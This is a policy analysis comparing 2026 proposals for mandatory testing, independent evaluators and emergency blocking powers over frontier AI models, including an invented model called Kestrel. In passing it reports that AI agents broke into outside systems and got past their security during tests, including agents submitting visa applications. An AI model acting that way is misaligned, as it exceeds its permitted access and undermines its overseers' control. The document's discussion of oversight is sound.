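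The financial conditions exempt small companies even if they train a large model. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested a stricter revenue threshold of about $100 million. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case it might make sense to add a threshold based on what a model can do.

The compulsory tests would cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. The list is close to OpenAI's, but it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic had included in its 2025 proposal. Anthropic's 2024 case for testing had also covered election integrity and harmful discrimination.

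State laws on these four risks would stay in force unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. Even then, Congress would override them only for the functions it had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Complying with federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic took this position while Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules.

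### Who would test the models

Developers would test their own models for all four risks and publish a summary. They would publish a system card for each release that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards than their earlier models. Every six months, they would also publish a risk report on their models as a whole, including much riskier models that they used only internally.

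Each developer would have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models, and could question its staff. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. It could not reveal trade secrets or national security information, but could otherwise publish its criticisms freely.

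Six months is very little time, since Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators. In 2023 it wanted high-quality red teaming to be available before the law required it. But a fixed date is harder to evade than OpenAI's condition that CAISI be ready first.

To keep evaluators honest, Anthropic suggested that they disclose their funding and any shares they hold in AI companies. The government or a common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was examining. The government could also rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

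The evaluators could be private organizations at first. Anthropic would like a government agency to develop the ability to do the same work, and eventually to supplement or even replace the private evaluators.

#### The part left to CAISI

Anthropic does not name CAISI anywhere in the framework. The closest it comes is a reference to "the national AI safety institute or equivalent body", which in the United States would presumably be CAISI. The table shows how it divides the work:

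| Task | Responsible body |
|---|---|
| Develop cyber evaluations and issue guidance as models cross thresholds | The national institute, working with intelligence agencies and national laboratories |
| Examine each developer's models and review its risk reports | At least one independent evaluator, with a government agency as a possible later alternative |
| Set standards for evaluators, and perhaps license and rate them | Government, with no body named |
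| Identify violations and pursue penalties | An unnamed "Agency" |
| Hear a developer's challenge | The courts |

The proposal therefore guarantees CAISI a role only in cyber evaluation and guidance. Congress could give each of the other government tasks to CAISI or to a new regulator. The proposal would also allow private assessors to carry out the main compulsory evaluation from the start.

This is a much smaller guaranteed role than in OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which describes CAISI as the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". Anthropic may have used general terms so that other countries could adapt the framework. It does not seem to want a weaker CAISI. The company says on its *Policy* page that it has advocated for well-funded teams inside NIST.

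### How the government could block a model

The Agency could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with their safeguards.

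The fourth is the only one about how dangerous the model is. It applies to the product as people use it, so a model that could write devastating cyberattacks would be acceptable if its filters reliably prevented this. Anthropic does not define a "significant" risk, so an evaluator who thought a model had a 2% chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack could not tell from the framework whether that was too high.

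The Agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict a model already in use. Developers that failed to carry out the required evaluations would face separate civil penalties, which would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

Anthropic presents the blocking power as a set of options that legislators can combine, and accepts that they might begin with something lighter. One option is to require the Agency to go to court for every penalty. For imminent catastrophic risks, the Agency could impose a measure that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option is to let developers challenge penalties through fast judicial review. The Agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and could not act on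 its own view of the risk.

Amodei's essay is stricter than the framework about releasing models. He compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly, and writes that the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed". The framework does not clearly require an outside evaluator to finish before each release. The system card is due when the developer releases the model, and the evaluator's published review covers a report that appears every six months. Most of the listed penalties would also come after a model was on the market. Congress would need to add a clear duty to wait for the outside evaluation if it wanted the system Amodei describes.

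### An invented example

The following company, model and dates are invented. A developer with $3 billion in annual AI revenue uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model called Kestrel. In the developer's own tests, Kestrel finds unknown flaws in hospital software and writes working attacks for a third of them. The developer adds filters to block requests for such attacks and gives the model to CAISI, which has 45 days to evaluate it. By day 45, CAISI has confirmed that Kestrel can write the attacks but has not finished testing the filters.

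#### Under OpenAI's rules

If CAISI is ready and the testing requirement is in force, the developer may release Kestrel on day 46 without penalty because CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI can warn the developer about what it has found so far, but the developer does not have to delay. Even if CAISI had completed the evaluation and found something alarming, the developer would only have had to publish the findings and explain its response.

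Federal agencies could not use Kestrel until it had undergone a recognized evaluation. If criminals got past the filters and attacked hospitals, the developer might face lawsuits. Officials who wanted to stop the release on day 46 would need another power, such as export controls.

#### Under Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's framework contains no deadline for a government test. In this example, Congress has added the same 45 days, without any right to release if the government is late, and CAISI is the developer's independent evaluator. If the developer releases Kestrel on day 46, the Agency could argue that CAISI did not have enough time for a proper evaluation. Giving CAISI too little time would be a violation whether or not Kestrel turned out to be dangerous, and the Agency could seek to ban the developer's next covered model until the developer corrected the violation.

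Suppose CAISI finishes on day 60 and finds that the filters are easy to evade. The Agency could argue that Kestrel poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. It could seek a fine and, if it considered the danger imminent, a temporary order restricting access to Kestrel. The developer could challenge this in court. If the filters had worked, Kestrel's hacking ability would not have given the Agency grounds to restrict it.

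If a private evaluator had already done a proper review and CAISI's test was additional, however, CAISI's delay would have no obvious legal effect. If the evaluator had found the risk acceptable, the Agency could not use CAISI's unfinished work to overrule that finding, because it may not act on a government assessment outside the required evaluation.

#### What separates the two plans

Kestrel could reach the public on day 46 under either plan. The main difference is that Anthropic's plan would let the government restrict it afterwards, though that power would be nearly useless if Kestrel were an open-weight model.

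If Congress made developers wait for the test result, as Amodei's essay proposes, Anthropic's plan would protect hospitals better but would allow the indefinite delay that OpenAI's deadline is meant to prevent. Anthropic does not discuss this problem. Letting other qualified evaluators run the test would reduce it, as would a deadline with a single extension, like the one in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill.

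### Objections to the proposal

#### Few companies would be covered

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues more generally that giving an agency power over releases will probably lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the companies it oversees.

Startups would be exempt, so the usual complaint that large companies can afford paperwork and startups cannot is fairly weak here. The rules could still favour Anthropic over its large rivals. Anthropic already publishes system cards and gives models to government testers, so the law would require less new work from it than from a company with weaker safety practices. Any law that made careless companies behave more like careful ones would give the careful ones this kind of advantage.

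In 2024, Anthropic responded to concerns about capture by arguing that testing organizations independent of large companies make it less likely. Its 2026 suggestions on shared funding and random assignment support this argument. However, companies would still have many opportunities to influence the standards that evaluators use, and Anthropic's rules against conflicts of interest apply to evaluators, not to the officials who would set those standards.

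Exempting most companies also leaves a safety gap, because a small company might find a cheap way to build a dangerous model. To address this, Anthropic proposes revising the threshold and preparing society for attacks from any source. For example, it wants the government to give the national cybersecurity agency enough funding to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as it does now, each within seven days. This would help protect against models exempt from testing, but it is an expensive substitute for testing them.

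#### AI has no equivalent of aviation standards

Aircraft inspectors can rely on decades of accident investigations and detailed engineering requirements, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable, especially for loss of control. Anthropic made much the same objection in a 2024 letter, where it cited aerospace as a mature industry in which prescriptive rules work. It guessed then that AI might reach that stage in two to three years, and it made its new proposal slightly less than two years later.

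Anthropic now acknowledges that AI evaluation is a young field and suggests starting with lighter enforcement. Its proposal also keeps technical standards out of the law and lets evaluators judge the overall risk. Amodei defends this flexibility with an example from Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that when requirements are a fixed list, minor ones can take 95% of the compliance effort while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

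This is a sensible way to write rules for a new technology, but it weakens the comparison with aviation. An aircraft maker can know in advance what its product must withstand, while an AI developer would depend on an evaluator's judgment about a "significant" risk, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree. The proposal would be more convincing if Anthropic had explained how the Agency should settle such a disagreement before it blocks a model.

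#### A government could abuse the veto

Anthropic had particular reason to fear political abuse of a power to block because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declined to reconsider the company's designation as a security risk. An administration that disliked a developer could use the power to ruin its product launch, or could try to win a concession on another issue by threatening to do so.

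Anthropic answers this objection in more detail than any other. The Agency could act only on the listed violations, it would have to treat similar models alike, and a court could overturn its decisions. These limits address the worry about a "political agenda" that Anthropic raised in 2024, while leaving the Agency the power to stop a dangerous model. But they depend on which options Congress chose, and a law with the veto but without court review would be much riskier.

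Political pressure could also shift to the choice of evaluators. If the government licenses, rates and assigns them, an administration could favour those likely to reach the conclusion it wants, and the Agency would be following the rules when it acted on their findings. Anthropic's proposal would require evaluators to be independent of AI developers, but it has no similar rule about independence from the government.

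The block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later that month showed that officials could already stop a release without any of these protections. The Cato Institute complained in July that nobody knew what had made such models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic's proposal would at least require a listed violation and let the developer challenge a block in court. But Anthropic did not ask Congress to make this the only way to block a model for safety reasons, so an administration could still bypass the new procedure by using export controls.

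## Developers' positions on binding federal rules since September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI again asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, this time without mentioning CAISI. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story, links the request to incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on the subject, also leaves out CAISI and relies mostly on private examiners. Congress had not passed it by the start of December.

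### OpenAI's request

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for "common testing and independent-assessment requirements" and for rules on cybersecurity and incident reporting. He did not repeat OpenAI's plan for CAISI to test models before release, but he referred readers to the company's June blueprint for the details, so OpenAI had presumably not dropped the plan. He also told Congress that OpenAI would support bills that differed from its own design.

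Two of the duties he named are direct responses to the agents' escape. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior (behavior that violates human intent or set limits) and demonstrate that their safeguards work. They would also have to promptly notify an outside organization in writing if a model under development got past its security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

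Lehane also wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. This was a substantive change from June, when OpenAI left the decision to release a model entirely to its developer. But he did not propose who should enforce the standards, and without an enforcer, the decision could remain with developers.

Stanciuc also asks for compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment. Lehane writes in his post that OpenAI already does this with its model Astra before wider use inside the company, but he did not ask Congress to require it of all developers. Such a legal requirement would apply to models that the public might never see.

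Stanciuc mainly objects that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on the list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Lehane partly answered this by asking Congress to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable models and to exempt startups.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. The bill grew out of the safety rules in their June draft, the Great American AI Act, and it sets heavier duties for bigger developers:

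| Developer | Who qualifies | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None required |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of whether the framework is good enough |

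The thresholds come from the 22 July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The computing threshold is ten times the one Anthropic proposed in June. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The developer would choose the auditor for each yearly audit and could pay it, but could not make the payment depend on the results. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would see unredacted documents and could question staff. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

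A company could pass this audit by following its own framework, even if that framework contained no test for biological weapons. The bill would therefore have the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require very large developers to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. These organizations would need a government license. They would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would also examine models that a company uses only internally.

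#### The standard for an acceptable risk

A licensed organization would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed materially to the incident, for example by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

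Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model would pass a simple cost-benefit test if its expected benefits exceeded that amount. A commercially successful model could therefore pass despite a considerable risk. Nobody can reliably estimate the 1% figure, and two assessors whose estimates differed by a factor of ten could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

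Anthropic's proposed standard, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", is vaguer than the bill's, but under it, a product's popularity cannot offset the danger. The bill's standard usefully counts what society would lose if a useful model stayed off the market, but it is less convincing when the people who benefit are not the ones at risk.

#### What happens after a bad assessment

An ordinary bad assessment would start an exchange of reports:

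1. The organization sends its findings and recommended corrections to the developer and the government.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the organization gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the developer sends the government a report that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the assessment.

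The bill does not clearly require the developer to carry out the corrections. Regulations might add that requirement, because they have to address "circumstances mandating corrective action". Refusing to hire an organization, or withholding access from it, could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

The rules would be much stricter if the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model. The secretary could also act without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who broke one willfully could go to prison.

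A developer could ask for a quick hearing before the department, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, so a wrongful provisional order could ruin a product launch in the meantime. In June, Anthropic had suggested stronger protection, under which an emergency measure would expire unless a court upheld it.

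The bill also goes further than Anthropic's proposal by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June block on Mythos and Fable, which rested on export controls. An administration could still cite another reason, such as foreign access to the technology, and a court would then have to decide what its real reason was.

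#### The role left to CAISI

Nothing in the bill requires a government test before release, and CAISI does not appear in it by name. In the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would have licensed the private organizations and received incident reports. The July bill gives both jobs to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. (It also shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours.)

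CAISI might have an indirect role. If the commerce secretary has published methods relevant to an emergency, the department must apply them before making its written finding. CAISI is the obvious office in the department to develop such methods and run the tests. A separate bill covers the center's status and budget, so CAISI's absence from this one doesn't mean the sponsors wanted to close it.

### What the developers said about the bill

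OpenAI endorsed part of the FRONTIER Act on 15 September. Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers in Washington that the company supported the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), which describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI had already proposed certified private assessors and annual audits in its June blueprint, so the new step was supporting them in a bill.

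OpenAI endorsed "parts" of the bill, but it is unclear whether those included the emergency orders. In June Lehane had thought it was too early for government approvals. Emergency orders differ from approvals because a developer can release a model without asking, and the government must then justify stopping it. OpenAI could therefore consistently accept emergency orders while opposing approvals.

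Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not seem to have said as much in public about the bill. Anthropic's earlier proposals overlap with it the most, since they asked for independent evaluators, disclosure and a limited power to block models. Microsoft argued in May that national-security testing needs expertise only governments have. If it still holds that view, it should doubt that private auditors can replace CAISI, though this is an inference from its general position, not from a comment on the bill.

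### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Three days after Lehane's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the call for slower development, but that support does not commit xAI to admitting evaluators.

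An evaluator embedded in a company could notice things that a pre-release test misses. The agents that caused trouble that summer did so while their developers were still training or testing them. A government tester who receives a nearly finished model cannot see what earlier versions did on the company's network. An embedded evaluator might see this, and could also compare what the company publishes with what its staff do.

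An evaluator who works every day beside a company's engineers may come to share their view of which risks are worth taking. Evaluators' independence would depend largely on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can publish criticism the company dislikes. Anthropic's June framework addressed some of these issues with a common fund and random assignment, but it proposed them for a law, and a voluntary pledge cannot stop a company from replacing an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

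### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Hindustan Times, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".

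This is quite different from what CAISI usually measures. A model built to excel at finding software flaws would be working as intended, however useful it was to criminals, and an auditor who applied the wording literally would have no reason to object. The wording suits the problem of escaped agents well, because it covers what a model does without being told to, which national-security tests have tended to neglect.

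According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Trump called the principles "morally binding", in effect admitting that no court will enforce them. Missing the deadlines that officials set on 3 December for auditors and internal controls would not break any law, though it would embarrass a company, especially after its chief executive had signed next to the president.

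### Private auditors and the government institute

The table compares the four plans with OpenAI's or another private company's examiner in place of, or beside, CAISI:

| Plan | Who examines the developer | Force | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI before release, plus certified private assessors | Compulsory if Congress enacts it | Tests models and certifies assessors |
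| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private auditors and licensed organizations | Compulsory if Congress enacts it | Not named |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Third parties inside the company | Voluntary pledge | None announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor the company hires | Voluntary | None announced |

Congress and the companies shifted their attention towards private examiners, but private auditors had not replaced CAISI's tests. The center's agreements with developers are separate from all four plans, and none of the plans would end them. Auditors check documents, staff and procedures, while CAISI mainly measures what a model can do. A licensed organization could run its own model tests under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill largely leaves the methods to the organization's plan, which the government would have to approve.

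Private auditors, like developers, lack the classified knowledge relevant to weapons tests. Some auditors could obtain security clearances, but the government would still have to decide what to show them.

The FRONTIER Act deals better than the accord with the risk that auditors will be lenient to the companies that pay them. The government would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short, unless the auditor had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. An auditor that kept quiet to please a client would therefore risk its whole business. The bill weakens this pressure somewhat by protecting licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

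Khan's argument for having government staff do the assessments also applies here, because the bill's two-step licensing would take time. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, and a very large developer would have up to a year after the first suitable license was issued to hire an organization. If no organization qualified, these developers would never have to hire one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

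On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so CAISI could end up further from decisions about frontier models even as its officials reported informally to the White House.

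The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the force's charter concerns the risks of AI, the reporting of breaches and hacks, and better responses "under existing authorities". That account does not mention compulsory testing.

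Clayton went a little further on 17 October. He said the American people wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and the force was considering whether to require developers to report incidents. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In his view, a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if nobody told it to.

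The administration, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors and OpenAI come closest to agreeing on incident reporting. Reporting may well become mandatory before testing does, because a report after an incident does not delay a product. A general reporting requirement would probably still need an act of Congress.

### Bills and drafts in November

The elections on 3 November changed the prospects for the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for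 recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would instead let the Homeland Security Department order a model slowed or shut down after a serious incident. The bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, disclosed just before the bill's introduction, began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

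Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill before the end of the year. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, with a federal floor. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, fewer than the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

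### Public support and private interests

The dispute over state law helps show how much the developers want binding rules. The preemption clause in the July bill targets three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Lehane had listed all three among the measures OpenAI supported. On 9 September he also endorsed four more California bills, including one that Governor Newsom signed that week, which sets up a system of independent AI assessors.

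OpenAI can explain this without contradicting itself. Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and Congress then turns them into a national law. But he also wrote that making rules uniform should not freeze them. A federal floor would let states keep improving on the national rules, which the July bill mostly would not. OpenAI's response to Trahan's full text should therefore be more informative than its support for audits, which it had already proposed.

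The industry's trade bodies more openly favor a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA had earlier asked Connecticut's governor, unsuccessfully, to veto a broad AI law. It was also not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. A company can ask for national safety rules in its own name while a trade body opposes the state rules that apply in the meantime.

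Political spending raises a similar doubt about OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida. Stanciuc notes that the money is Brockman's, not the company's, and that OpenAI's policy staff really do support bills in California. Brockman's spending and the staff's support are compatible if OpenAI objects to particular state rules, not to all of them. Still, legislators who hear from both the company and the fund could reasonably wonder which to believe.

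Companies have to report which issues they lobbied on but not which side they took, so lobbying disclosures would not establish developers' positions on binding federal rules. Draft amendments would be better evidence, but no developer seems to have published any for the FRONTIER Act.
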